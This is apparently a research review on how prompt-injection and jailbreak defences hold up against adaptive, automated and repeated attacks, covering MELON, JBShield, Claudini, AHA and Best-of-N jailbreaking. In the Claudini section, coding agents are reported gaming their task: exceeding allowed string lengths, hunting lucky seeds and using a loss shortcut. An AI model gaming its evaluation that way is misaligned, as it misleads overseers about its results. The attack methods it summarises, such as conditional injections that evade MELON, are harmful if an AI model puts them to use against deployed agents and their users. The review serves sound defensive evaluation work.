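The last two defences depend on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret word and tells it to repeat the word while ignoring the incoming text. If the detector doesn't repeat the word, it has presumably followed instructions in the text instead, and the defence rejects the text. The designers trained the detector with adaptive attacks in mind and reported that it missed almost none.

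Nasr and colleagues attacked a model that had been told either to judge a text's sentiment or to classify it as spam or not spam, and tried to make it do the other task. Their reinforcement-learning attack got past the detector every time, and the model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. The attack text redefined the assigned task, for instance by treating sentiment as one clue to whether a message was spam, rather than ordering the model to abandon that task.

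MELON runs the agent twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by a harmless one to summarise the material the agent had read. A summarising agent has no reason to take an action such as sending an email, so if it takes the same action in both runs, the instruction probably came from the material.

On Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, the search attack reached an ASR of 76% without any information about MELON. Through trial and error, it found injections that worked only in the first run. When the researchers gave the attacker model a full description of the defence, it soon started writing conditional injections, which tell the agent to behave innocently if its task is to summarise, and the ASR rose to 95%. Hiding MELON's design therefore lowered the ASR by about 19 percentage points, but attackers can learn the design from the paper describing it.

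### People and automated search

Contest participants broke all 40 challenges. At least one person succeeded in each of 29 scenarios that the search attack also attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them within its 800 queries.

That comparison favours the people because it treats everyone who attempted a scenario, often hundreds of contestants, as one attacker, whereas the search had a single run and its results vary a lot from run to run. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two broke fewer than the search did. A skilled person and the search were thus roughly equal, but the crowd beat both, so a defence that has faced only automated attacks may well have weaknesses that a crowd would find.

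### How much does knowing the defence add?

Nasr and colleagues' attacks searched harder than the original tests and, unlike them, adapted to the defence. An earlier experiment helps to separate these two effects. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight prompt-injection defences on agents built from two small open-weight models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B. They used 100 test cases and had white-box access to both agent and defence. Their adaptive attacks had an ASR above 50% against every defence.

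One of the eight was a perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability. It caught 65% of attacks containing GCG's strings, which usually look like gibberish. When Zhan and colleagues switched to an algorithm that builds more natural text, the filter caught 1%. Another defence paraphrased incoming text to scramble any tuned string. They got around it by tuning a string that the paraphraser would rewrite into a working attack.

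For these two defences they also tried optimised strings made without regard to any defence, which shows how much the tailoring added.

| Defence | Agent | ASR, optimised but not tailored | ASR, tailored to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter | Llama-3-8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama-3-8B | 8% | 54% |

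In three of the four comparisons, tailoring the attack to the defence more than doubled the success rate. The models tested were weak even by 2025 standards. Zhan and colleagues also attacked each defence alone, so a combination might have been harder to break.

JBShield, a more sophisticated jailbreak defence, had a reported attack success rate (ASR) of 0% in some settings, even against attacks meant to be adaptive. It uses the model's internal activity to compute one score for harmful content and another for signs of a jailbreak. It blocks a prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds, so an attacker can get through by pushing either score below its threshold. The attack in *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) lowered only the harmfulness score.

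The first attack on Llama-3-8B suppressed the model's tendency to refuse but took no account of the JBShield defence. It succeeded on 6.1% of the prompts for which it produced a candidate. The final attack suppressed both refusal and JBShield's harmfulness score. It succeeded on 47 of 100 requests, or 53.4% of the 88 for which it produced a candidate. An attack on the harmfulness score alone also succeeded on 47 requests, which suggests that nearly all the gain came from targeting the detector. JBShield can also correct the model's internal activity instead of just blocking the prompt, and the best attack success rate was 30.7% when it did so.

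Derya and Sunar then built a replacement that compares internal activity at 15 points with the patterns of ordinary prompts. Their best adaptive attack on it succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as many steps. Readers should treat that result with some caution because the pair attacked their own defence on a single model. The replacement also caught only 58% of prompts from PAIR, an older method in which a language model writes natural-sounding jailbreaks.

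An attack doesn't always need to be tailored to a defence to break it. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) attacked web-browsing agents with pop-ups asking them to sign in, pass a security check or allow notifications. The text looks harmless, and the malicious address behind the button doesn't appear on screen. They tested ten defences for agents that see only screenshots and eleven for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links. After at most ten rounds of adaptation per page, the attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average for both kinds of agent.

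But nine of the eleven defences for the second kind had already failed at least 87% of the time on fixed pages that used a new type of attack, before any adaptation. Several defences, including two versions of a detector called WARD, had stopped every attack of an older type, in which the pop-up openly states its malicious purpose.

Adaptation made the most difference against the defences that had coped with the new pages. The share of attacks that got past SnapGuard, which inspects screenshots, rose from 15.9% to 80.6%. Nearly all its earlier alarms had come from a visual-complexity check that plain borders in the screenshots happened to trigger, so its good initial result had little to do with recognising attacks. After Zhang and colleagues retrained WARD on their fixed pages, it blocked all of those attacks but raised false alarms on 76.7% of harmless pop-ups for one kind of agent and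 38.9% for the other.

Static tests can also hide large differences between models. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for browser agents, the original injections succeeded on 0.49% of tasks against GPT-5.5 and 0.59% against Kimi K2, so the two looked equally safe. When the attacker could revise each injection, with up to 64 attempts per task, the rates rose to 65.23% and 95.41%. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), the attack success rate on older cases was zero for every configuration, with or without a defence. On newly written cases, it was 17.5% with no defence and 20% with MELON.

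Some re-tests have found smaller changes. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences on a small open-weight model. The highest attack success rate for each defence averaged 21.7% under static attacks and 41.8% under adaptive ones. Attacks on PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign succeeded at most 50% of the time, far below Nasr and colleagues' figures. The two studies used different targets and attackers, so their results don't conflict, but they show that the term "adaptive" doesn't specify how strong an attack is.

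Defences that restrict what an agent may do are a separate case. Nasr and colleagues did not test those that fix the agent's plan before it reads untrusted text, because most of their attacks couldn't have worked against them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a handmade adaptive attack on a defence that limits the agent's actions. The attack did no better than the standard one, succeeding 2.6% of the time compared with 4.2%.

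### Were the attackers' budgets realistic?

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. That is their answer to the objection that few real attackers would go to this much trouble. Security researchers conventionally assume an attacker with ample computing power. A defence can legitimately rely on computational difficulty, as encryption does, but only if breaking it would take more computing than anyone has. Nasr and colleagues think a defence that a cluster of ordinary graphics chips can break in 24 hours doesn't meet that standard.

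Their own figures are a stronger reply, at least for the search attack. Where it succeeded, it needed a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the defence and model. Those medians leave out the cases it never broke, but a hobbyist could run that many queries. The attacks on web agents needed no more than ten rounds.

Some defences last longer. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes 500-round attack campaigns against systems holding confidential information. The strongest defences that relied on the model's own judgement lasted 247 to 277 rounds before they failed, so a tester who stopped at 200 would have greatly overrated them.

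### Can the figures be compared?

Nasr and colleagues say their results don't rank the defences. They used each defence's original benchmark where they could, and chose whichever attack they thought most likely to work. The attack success rates of 100% against Circuit Breakers and 71% against PIGuard come from different tasks, attackers and definitions of success, but each shows that the defence failed.

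The researchers tested seven of the prompt-injection defences with the same search method on the same 80 AgentDojo cases, though they dropped some cases for Protect AI's detector. The table shows the results on two models.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static ASR | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search ASR | GPT-5 Mini, static ASR | GPT-5 Mini, search ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
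| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, so that model would have scored nearly perfectly with any defence, or with none. The search attack showed that the model was vulnerable, though Spotlighting and PIGuard made it noticeably harder to break. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would produce high success rates there too, but they didn't test this. Gaps of a few points mean little because the search's results vary so much between runs.

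Comparing attacks from different research teams is even harder. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) attributes this to a lack of reproducible implementations. In its tests, an attack from a public toolkit succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios, while the researchers' own attack succeeded in 6 with a modest limit of 25 queries.

### Can a broken filter still stop casual attackers?

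Nasr and colleagues call filters useful but limited, since they are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated attacks. The static test is much like someone copying a known attack from the internet, so its results give an idea of how useful filters are. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard cut the static attack's success rate from 30% to zero, and Protect AI's detector halved it. PromptGuard and Model Armor barely changed it. But the two filters that helped most were also the two that cut the agent's ordinary performance to 39%.

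The contest provides a second, rougher measure, because the researchers think inexperienced people may have sent in most of the attempts. In one task on a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. So MELON probably makes a typical attempt much less likely to work, even though a determined attacker gets through. With PromptGuard, the success rate was higher, at 23.8% of submissions on Gemini 2.5 Flash compared with 9.3% without the filter. A filter is unlikely to help attackers, so the rise more likely reflects who took part and how many times they resubmitted an attack that already worked. These factors could also explain some of MELON's apparent benefit.

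## Does a more capable attacker model break more defences?

Nasr and colleagues' search attack used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its prompt injections, so its success rates depend partly on how well that model writes them. Developers release stronger models every few months. If those models are also better attackers, a defence's robustness score will fall with each release, even if nobody changes the defence or invents a new attack.

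More capable attacker models tend to succeed more often, sometimes by a wide margin. But the method a model follows, and the earlier attacks it can build on, can matter as much as the choice of model.

### The capability gap

The most systematic evidence comes from Panfilov and colleagues' *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025). Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The study paired attacker and target language models and ran four attack methods in which the attacker writes jailbreaks in ordinary language, much as a human tester would. The attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests from HarmBench. An early version of the paper covered more than 500 pairs and called the resulting pattern a scaling law. The current version covers more than 600 and, more accurately, calls it a trend.

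They measured each model's general ability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question, on subjects from law to physics. To compare two models, they first convert each score p, written as a fraction, to a logit:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The fraction inside the brackets is the odds of a correct answer. A score of 0.50 gives odds of 1 and a logit of 0, and a score of 0.80 gives odds of 4 and a logit of 1.39. Logits stretch the ends of the scale, so a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 raises the logit nearly four times as much as a rise from 0.50 to 0.55. That seems reasonable, since the first rise halves a model's errors and the second removes only a tenth of them.

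The capability gap is the attacker's logit minus the target's. The fitted curve is

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

The slope of 1.73 is steep. If the attacker's odds of answering an exam question correctly double, the odds that an attack succeeds rise about 3.3-fold. If the target's odds of answering correctly double instead, the odds that an attack succeeds fall by the same factor.

For example, a target that scores 0.62 has a logit of 0.490 and an attacker that scores 0.40 has a logit of −0.405, so the gap is −0.895. The curve gives 1.73 × (−0.895) − 0.79 = −2.34, which converts back to an attack success rate of about 9%. An attacker that matches the target at 0.62 has a gap of zero and succeeds about 31% of the time. One that scores 0.80 succeeds about 68% of the time. The target's robustness score therefore drops from 91 to 69 to 32 as the attacker improves, even though the target does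 not change.

The curve also shows how a robustness score can rise just because the target has become more capable than the attacker. Suppose a company always tests with an attacker that scores 0.62, while its own models improve from 0.62 to 0.80. On this curve, the attack success rate falls from 31% to 9%, and the company might credit its safety training. But an attacker that had improved as much as the target would still succeed 31% of the time.

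### How far to trust the curve

The slope is easier to trust than the intercept of −0.79, which sets the success rate when attacker and target are equally capable. The appendix to *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* gives a separate intercept for each target, and 19 of the 23 targets that follow the general pattern have positive intercepts. A positive intercept means an equally capable attacker succeeds more than half the time, so −0.79 can't describe a typical target. A misplaced minus sign would explain the mismatch, and a difference in how the two fits pool the data might too, but both explanations are guesses.

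The intercept's sign greatly affects the predictions. The table repeats the example with the intercept as published and with its sign reversed.

| Attacker's exam score | Gap to a target at 0.62 | ASR, intercept −0.79 | ASR, intercept +0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −0.90 | 9% | 32% |
| 0.62 | 0 | 31% | 69% |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 68% | 91% |

In both columns, the strongest attacker's success rate is 59 percentage points higher than the weakest's. The claim that better attackers break more defences therefore doesn't depend on the intercept, but the curve can't reliably predict the success rate for a particular pair of models.

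Early Llama models from Meta are clear outliers, so general ability can't be the only thing that decides how hard a model is to break. The obvious other candidate is the developer's safety training. Newer models usually score higher on exams, but their developers have also had longer to learn from published jailbreaks. If more capable targets resist better, either ability or safety training could be the reason.

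It is similarly hard to tell which of an attacker model's abilities make it successful. A model with a high exam score is usually also better at following long instructions, keeping track of a conversation and learning from a failed attempt, and any of these might make it a good attacker. Panfilov and colleagues found that attack success correlated with high scores on the exam's social science sections. That may mean that knowing how to persuade people helps, but a correlation with part of an exam is weak evidence about the cause.

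The evidence is also weaker than the number of pairs makes it look, because the 600 or so pairs come from a few dozen models. Each model appears in many pairs, so one unusual model can shift many points at once. Each success rate also comes from only 50 requests, so its standard error can be up to 7 percentage points.

The trend is still plausible, but to show that ability causes it, researchers would have to change only the attacker model. Mao and colleagues' work on coding agents, discussed below, includes a small test of that kind.

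### Will human attackers fall behind?

If success depends on the gap between the attacker's ability and the target's, an attacker whose ability stays fixed will succeed less often as targets improve. Panfilov and colleagues assign human attackers a fixed score of 0.898 and so forecast that people will become less effective against future models.

On the published curve, an attacker that scores 0.898 succeeds 64% of the time against a target that scores 0.80, 30% against one at 0.90 and 11% against one at 0.95. If the sign of the intercept were reversed, the last figure would be 37%. The predicted success rate falls steeply with either sign as the target's score rises, but how soon people stop being useful as testers depends heavily on the intercept, whose sign is in doubt.

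The score of 0.898 is questionable too. It matches an estimate of how well human experts would do on MMLU, the older and easier exam that MMLU-Pro replaced. Reaching it would take an expert in each subject, so hardly any individual would score that high. There is also little reason to think that exam scores measure how well a person can talk a model into something, since many good human attackers would probably do badly in subjects such as physics.

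Exam scores are also a poor measure near the maximum. When a model's score rises from 0.50 to 0.51, its predicted log-odds of success as an attacker rise by 0.07, but when it rises from 0.90 to 0.91, they rise by 0.20. A few badly written questions can therefore shift the forecast most at high scores, which is the range the forecast is about.

Finally, people can work together and use tools. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, the crowd broke scenarios that the automated search did not. People who use attacker models also become better attackers with each new model release. The forecast applies best to one person typing prompts by hand for 25 attempts, and may well be right in that case.

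### Capability and robustness in a public contest

Human attackers are also useful for testing whether more capable models resist attacks better. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed the public hijacking contest that CAISI also described. The same pool of people attacked all 13 models, so the attackers' ability stayed roughly constant across targets. The site gave the models random names, so participants couldn't easily target a model they expected to be weak. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and, in most scenarios, hid it from the user. About 3% of attempts succeeded.

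The organisers compared how often attacks succeeded against each model with the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard graduate-level science questions. The correlation was −0.31, on a scale from −1 to 1. More capable models tended to resist attacks slightly better, as the curve predicts, but a correlation this weak would mean that capability accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between models. If capability made no difference, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong about 30% of the time.

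A model's capability is only loosely related to how often attacks on it succeed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% on Kimi K2. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw ability.

Within a model family, where training is presumably more alike, the more capable models were harder to break, as expected. Attacks succeeded on 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the largest of the three Claude models, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against Haiku 4.5. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was both more capable and harder to break than Nova 1 Premier. This is only five models, but the results fit the idea that greater capability helps a target resist attacks when training is similar.

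The contest doesn't refute Panfilov and colleagues. With 13 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, so the contest could easily have missed a moderate effect. All 13 were also leading models, and any relationship is harder to see among similar models. Most of them ran with extended reasoning switched off, but their exam scores came from elsewhere and may have been measured with it on. The attacks also differed, because a jailbreak asks for something the model should recognise as harmful, whereas many of the contest's injections asked for something ordinary, such as marking an email as read, that was harmful only because of the user's situation.

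The contest does rule out using a capability score in place of a security test. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 would have looked the same to a buyer who compared their exam results.

Comparisons between a new model and its predecessor need particular care because the attacks may have been developed on the older model. After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks on the original models and on two others. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Some of that difference is probably a real improvement, but the collection included attacks that participants had developed on Gemini 2.5 Pro and none developed on Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the contest.

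### Agents that write attack algorithms

In the experiments so far, an attacker model writes the text of each attack. A capable coding agent can instead write the program that searches for attacks, as human researchers did when they invented GCG. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) gave this job to AI agents, mostly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 running in the coding tool Claude Code.

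The agent starts with the code and results of 33 published attack methods, nearly all related to GCG, and a script that scores any method it writes. It then repeatedly reads the results so far, writes a new method or a variation on an old one, runs it on a computing cluster, and studies the outcome. Each new method joins the collection, so later attempts can build on it. People step in only if the agent gets stuck or begins to cheat.

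Like GCG, these methods tune a short string of tokens, x, until the target produces a particular reply, t. They try to minimise

L(x) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the target assigns to each token of the reply, given the prompt containing x and the reply so far. A loss of zero means that the target is certain to give the chosen reply. All methods had the same computing budget and string length, so a new method couldn't win just by running for longer. They all need white-box access.

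The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that reads messages and labels them safe or unsafe under a given policy. The attack was meant to make the model skip its reasoning and label a harmful request as safe. The agent developed its methods on one harmful request, and the researchers then tested them on 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

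| Method | Loss on the development request | Loss on new requests | ASR on new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAO | 0.01 | 1.23 | 30% |
| MAC | 0.03 | 1.02 | 40% |
| I-GCG | 0.02 | 0.91 | 47.5% |
| Claude, first run | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |
| Claude, second run | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |

I-GCG was the strongest of the 33 published methods here. Replacing it with Claude's best method lowers the filter's robustness score from 52.5 to 20. The older methods did better on the development request but worse on new ones, so Claude's advantage was in finding methods that carry over to new requests. Claude's figures are slightly inflated because each is the highest success rate among about 100 methods from that run, and with only 40 requests, the top result will be partly due to luck. But luck alone is unlikely to explain a lead of more than 30 percentage points, and the two runs reached similar results with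 quite different algorithms.

The second experiment tested whether such methods would work on a target the agent had never seen. Claude developed them on three small models, trying to make each model output ten random tokens. Random tokens have no meaning to exploit, so only a better search can lower the loss. The researchers then used the best of these methods for prompt injection against the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, to make it print "Hacked" instead of an answer. The method succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the best published method succeeded on 82%, even after automated tuning. Printing one word is a much easier goal than making an agent send someone's data to a stranger, so the 100% success rate doesn't mean that every injection would work.

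*Claudini* argues that any new defence should have to withstand this kind of automated search before anyone believes its robustness claims. That is a sensible minimum, at least for models whose weights the tester has, but it wouldn't be enough. The injections that got past the filters in Nasr and colleagues' tests were plausible office notes, and an algorithm that tunes strings of tokens isn't especially likely to produce those.

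### What the agents needed

The agents made most of their progress by combining two or three published methods and adjusting the settings. Their few new ideas were mainly ways to get the search unstuck, such as randomly changing a few tokens after a long stretch without improvement. Their approach still worked better than using conventional software to tune the published methods. The software ran 100 trials on each of 25 methods, and Claude beat the software's best result in its sixth experiment.

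The researchers withheld the library to see how much the agents' results depended on earlier work. The agents had only basic GCG to start from, though they could still use the internet. The table shows the lowest loss each agent reached on the random-token task with one of the small models.

| Agent's model | With all 33 methods | With GCG only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 2.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 6.03 |

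Opus 4.6 without the library did worse than GPT-5.5 with it. Opus 4.6 found one published improvement online and downloaded a small extra model to use it, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings. These are single runs, so the exact numbers may differ in repeat runs, but the drop without the library is very large for both models. An attacker's strength evidently depends on the resources available to it, and the public collection of attacks keeps growing whether or not models improve.

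Results also depended on the model, but the ranking did not clearly follow general ability. With the full library, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, did about as well as Opus 4.6 on new random targets, with a loss of 0.24 compared with 0.26. GPT-5.5 did worse, with a loss of 2.10, and GLM-5.1's loss of 3.64 was worse than the 2.45 of the best conventionally tuned method. The agents also used different coding tools, which may account for some of the differences.

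A shortcut also complicates GPT-5.5's poor result. Within eight attempts, the model found that the string it was tuning was longer than the reply it had to force, so it could start with the reply already in the string. This gave the lowest loss of any method, 0.04, but was of little use as an attack, and the researchers told the model to stop using it. On MetaSecAlign, the shortcut did worse than the tuned published methods, while GPT-5.5's best legitimate method succeeded 92% of the time.

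Claude also cheated late in its first run against the OpenAI filter. After it had run out of real improvements, it began using longer strings than the rules allowed, searching for lucky random seeds and starting each search from the previous best answer. The loss on the development request fell sharply, but the methods did no better on new requests. A more capable agent may be better at finding such tricks, which makes it more important to test its attacks on cases it hasn't seen.

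### Automating attacks on image defences

Claudini's agents looked for general methods. AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether an agent can break particular defences. The agent has to produce altered images that get past each of 75 defences for image classifiers. Carlini, Tramèr and others used to do this work by hand.

According to *Claudini*, the best agents broke 21% of the real defences and 75% of exercise-style ones, which resemble the puzzles in security competitions. One likely reason for the difference is that real defences come with untidy research code, which an agent has to understand before it can attack the defence. The exercises may also just be easier to break.

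Both scores come from the 2025 paper, and coding agents have improved greatly since, so 21% is probably far below what they can do today. Even at that rate, an agent could have overturned about one in five published defences without a specialist's help. Expertise had been one of the main requirements for testing a defence properly, and it is the one that better models are most likely to reduce.

### Exchanging the attacker model

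*Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to a controlled test of the attacker model. Its system, AHA, attacks the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, each running one of three models from Chinese developers. AHA saves explanations of why attacks work, rather than the attacks themselves.

AHA first writes down a hypothesis about a weakness and what result would refute it. For example, it might propose that an agent will perform a privileged action for anyone who claims to own the system. Seeing the agent check the claim would refute this. AHA then designs and runs an attack. A separate AI agent reads the record of the attack and decides whether the hypothesis was confirmed, refuted or neither.

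An explanation has to pass a threshold before AHA keeps it for later use. It needs at least three confirmations, including one attack that succeeded, and

(confirmations + 1) / (conclusive tests + 2) ≥ 0.6.

Three confirmations in four conclusive tests give 4/6, or 0.67, which passes, while three in five give 4/7, or 0.57, which doesn't. Adding 1 to the confirmations and 2 to the conclusive tests keeps a few lucky results from counting as near-certainty.

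In the final test, AHA used its saved explanations to write one attack for each new case, with no retries. It succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the strongest of five other automated methods. The attacks that came with the three test sets, which anyone could copy, did better than those five methods, succeeding 37.0% of the time when averaged in the same way. AHA's lead over the best alternative was therefore 10 percentage points.

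The comparison also wasn't fair at first, because AHA used Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 to find and write its attacks, while the other methods used Alibaba's Qwen-3.7-Max to generate theirs. Mao and colleagues reran AHA with Qwen-3.7-Max, against Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. AgentHazard tests whether a user can lead the agent into harm over several messages, AgentDyn tests prompt injection, and DTap tests both. The last column leaves out the AutoRISE method because part of it ran on a different model.

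| Test set | Cases | AHA with Claude Opus 4.8 | AHA with Qwen-3.7-Max | Best other method with Qwen-3.7-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard | 90 | 85.6% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| AgentDyn | 56 | 37.5% | 33.9% | 23.2% |
| DTap | 98 | 59.2% | 53.1% | 52.0% |

Opus 4.8 did better on all three test sets, as one would expect if a stronger model makes a stronger attacker. It led by 14 cases on AgentHazard, 2 on AgentDyn and 6 on DTap, but only the AgentHazard difference is clearly more than chance. The experiment also used only two attacker models and one target, which is too few to show whether attack success rises along anything like Panfilov and colleagues' curve.

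On AgentHazard, AHA's lead over the best other method vanished once both used Qwen-3.7-Max, so the better model, rather than the method, seems to account for the whole lead. On AgentDyn, AHA kept about three quarters of its lead, so most of it came from the method.

Mao and colleagues also removed parts of AHA while keeping the stronger model, Opus 4.8. Without the requirement to state in advance what would refute a hypothesis, success against Claude Code fell by about 11 percentage points, averaged over the three test sets and three target models. Replacing Opus 4.8 with Qwen-3.7-Max had lowered success by about 8 points on average, but that comparison used only DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the target model. A tester who upgraded to a better model but dropped the requirement could end up with a weaker attacker than before.

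## How do more attempts, more computing power and more access change the score?

An attacker can lower a target's robustness score without gaining skill, just by trying more often. A language model's output is partly random, so a prompt that fails once may work the next time. A slightly different prompt may also work where the first never would. Attack success rate at k (ASR@k) is the share of test cases that the attacker breaks at least once within k attempts.

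### From one attempt to a hundred

Suppose every attempt on a case succeeds with the same chance p, independently of the others. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of breaking a test case, ten attempts will break it about 10% of the time, 100 attempts 63%, and 500 attempts more than 99%.

Real success rates usually rise more slowly than the formula predicts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a test by the security company Gray Swan, which took attacks from a contest among human testers and kept those that worked on several models. The card charts the results after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, transcribed the values from the chart in Anthropic's launch announcement. The table compares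 them with what the formula predicts from the one-attempt figure.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | Formula for 10 | 100 attempts | Formula for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% | 63.0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 53% | 72.4% | over 99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 58% | 85.6% | over 99% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 74% | 87.8% | over 99% |
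| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 74% | 92.0% | over 99% |

The formula goes wrong mainly because 4.7% is an average over cases that differ greatly. If each attempt had a 7.5% chance of success on 63% of the cases and no chance on the rest, the attack success rate would be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after 100, almost exactly what Gray Swan measured. By 100 attempts, the attacker would have broken nearly all the easy cases, and further attempts on the hard ones would fail.

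But those three measurements can't show whether the hard cases are impossible to break. If each attempt on them had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the results after 100 attempts would be nearly the same as if they were impossible, but after 10,000 attempts the overall success rate would be 86% instead of 63%.

Repeated attempts can also succeed less often than the formula predicts because they are too alike. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, sending that prompt 100 times amounts to one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) argues that ASR@k is meaningful only if the attempts differ, either because the attacker varies the prompt or because the target or its defence behaves randomly. It recommends checking this by dividing the number of distinct responses per case by the number of attempts. In its main experiments, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00.

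Testers don't need a separate experiment for each k. If they have stored M attempts on a case and s of them succeeded, the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one success is

1 − C(M − s, k) / C(M, k),

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of M. With 2 successes in 200 attempts, this gives an ASR@10 of 9.8% for that case. Averaging over cases gives the ASR@10 for the whole test. This works for attempts made independently, but not for an attacker who learns from each failure, because then the order matters.

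### Counting attempts or counting scenarios

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 shows how much the robustness score depends on whether testers count attempts or scenarios. An automated attacker, tuned beforehand on older models, made 200 attempts to plant instructions in each of 40 coding scenarios. Only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, or about 45 out of 8,000, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. The robustness score is therefore 99.4 per attempt and 67.5 per scenario.

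If all scenarios had been equally hard, those 45 or so successes would have been spread across about 27 of them, since 1 − 0.9944^200 is 0.67. The successes were even more concentrated when the model operated a computer through its screen.

| Claude Opus 5, with extended thinking | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Expected if equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 |
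| Coding, with a filter on incoming text | 0.18% | 4 of 40 | 12 |
| Computer use | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 |

Coding and computer use look equally safe when measured per attempt. But the attacker broke 13 coding scenarios, a third of the total, and only one computer-use scenario, which accounted for all 15 or so of the successful computer-use attempts. A developer would probably respond differently to these two results, because one weak scenario may have a specific, fixable cause, while 13 suggest a more general weakness.

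The two measures can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added the filter to another model, Claude Mythos 5, the share of successful coding attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. The filter probably did not make the model weaker, because with so few successes, chance can spread them over a few more scenarios.

The published figures for Opus 4.5 vary just as widely. In the public hijacking contest, 0.5% of attempts against it succeeded. In Anthropic's coding test, with extended thinking, the success rate was 0.3% for one attempt and 10.0% for 200. On Gray Swan's benchmark, it was 63.0% for 100 attempts. For its browser extension, Anthropic gave the attacker 100 attempts per web environment and reported a 1.4% success rate with its newest safeguards. That rate is a share of the attacks the model encountered, so it doesn't measure how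 many environments the attacker broke. The attacks and tasks also differed across these tests, so quoting only one figure can make the model look nearly immune or easy to break.

### The power law in Best-of-N jailbreaking

In December 2024, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues) showed that simple repetition can be an effective attack. A program took a harmful request, randomly scrambled letters, changed capitals and altered characters, and sent the result to the target. It repeated this with new random changes until the target complied or the program had made N attempts. It needed only the target's text replies.

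Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, asking once in plain words worked for 0.6% of 159 HarmBench requests. The program broke 41% of them within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. For most models, success roughly followed a power law,

−ln(ASR) = a × N^(−b),

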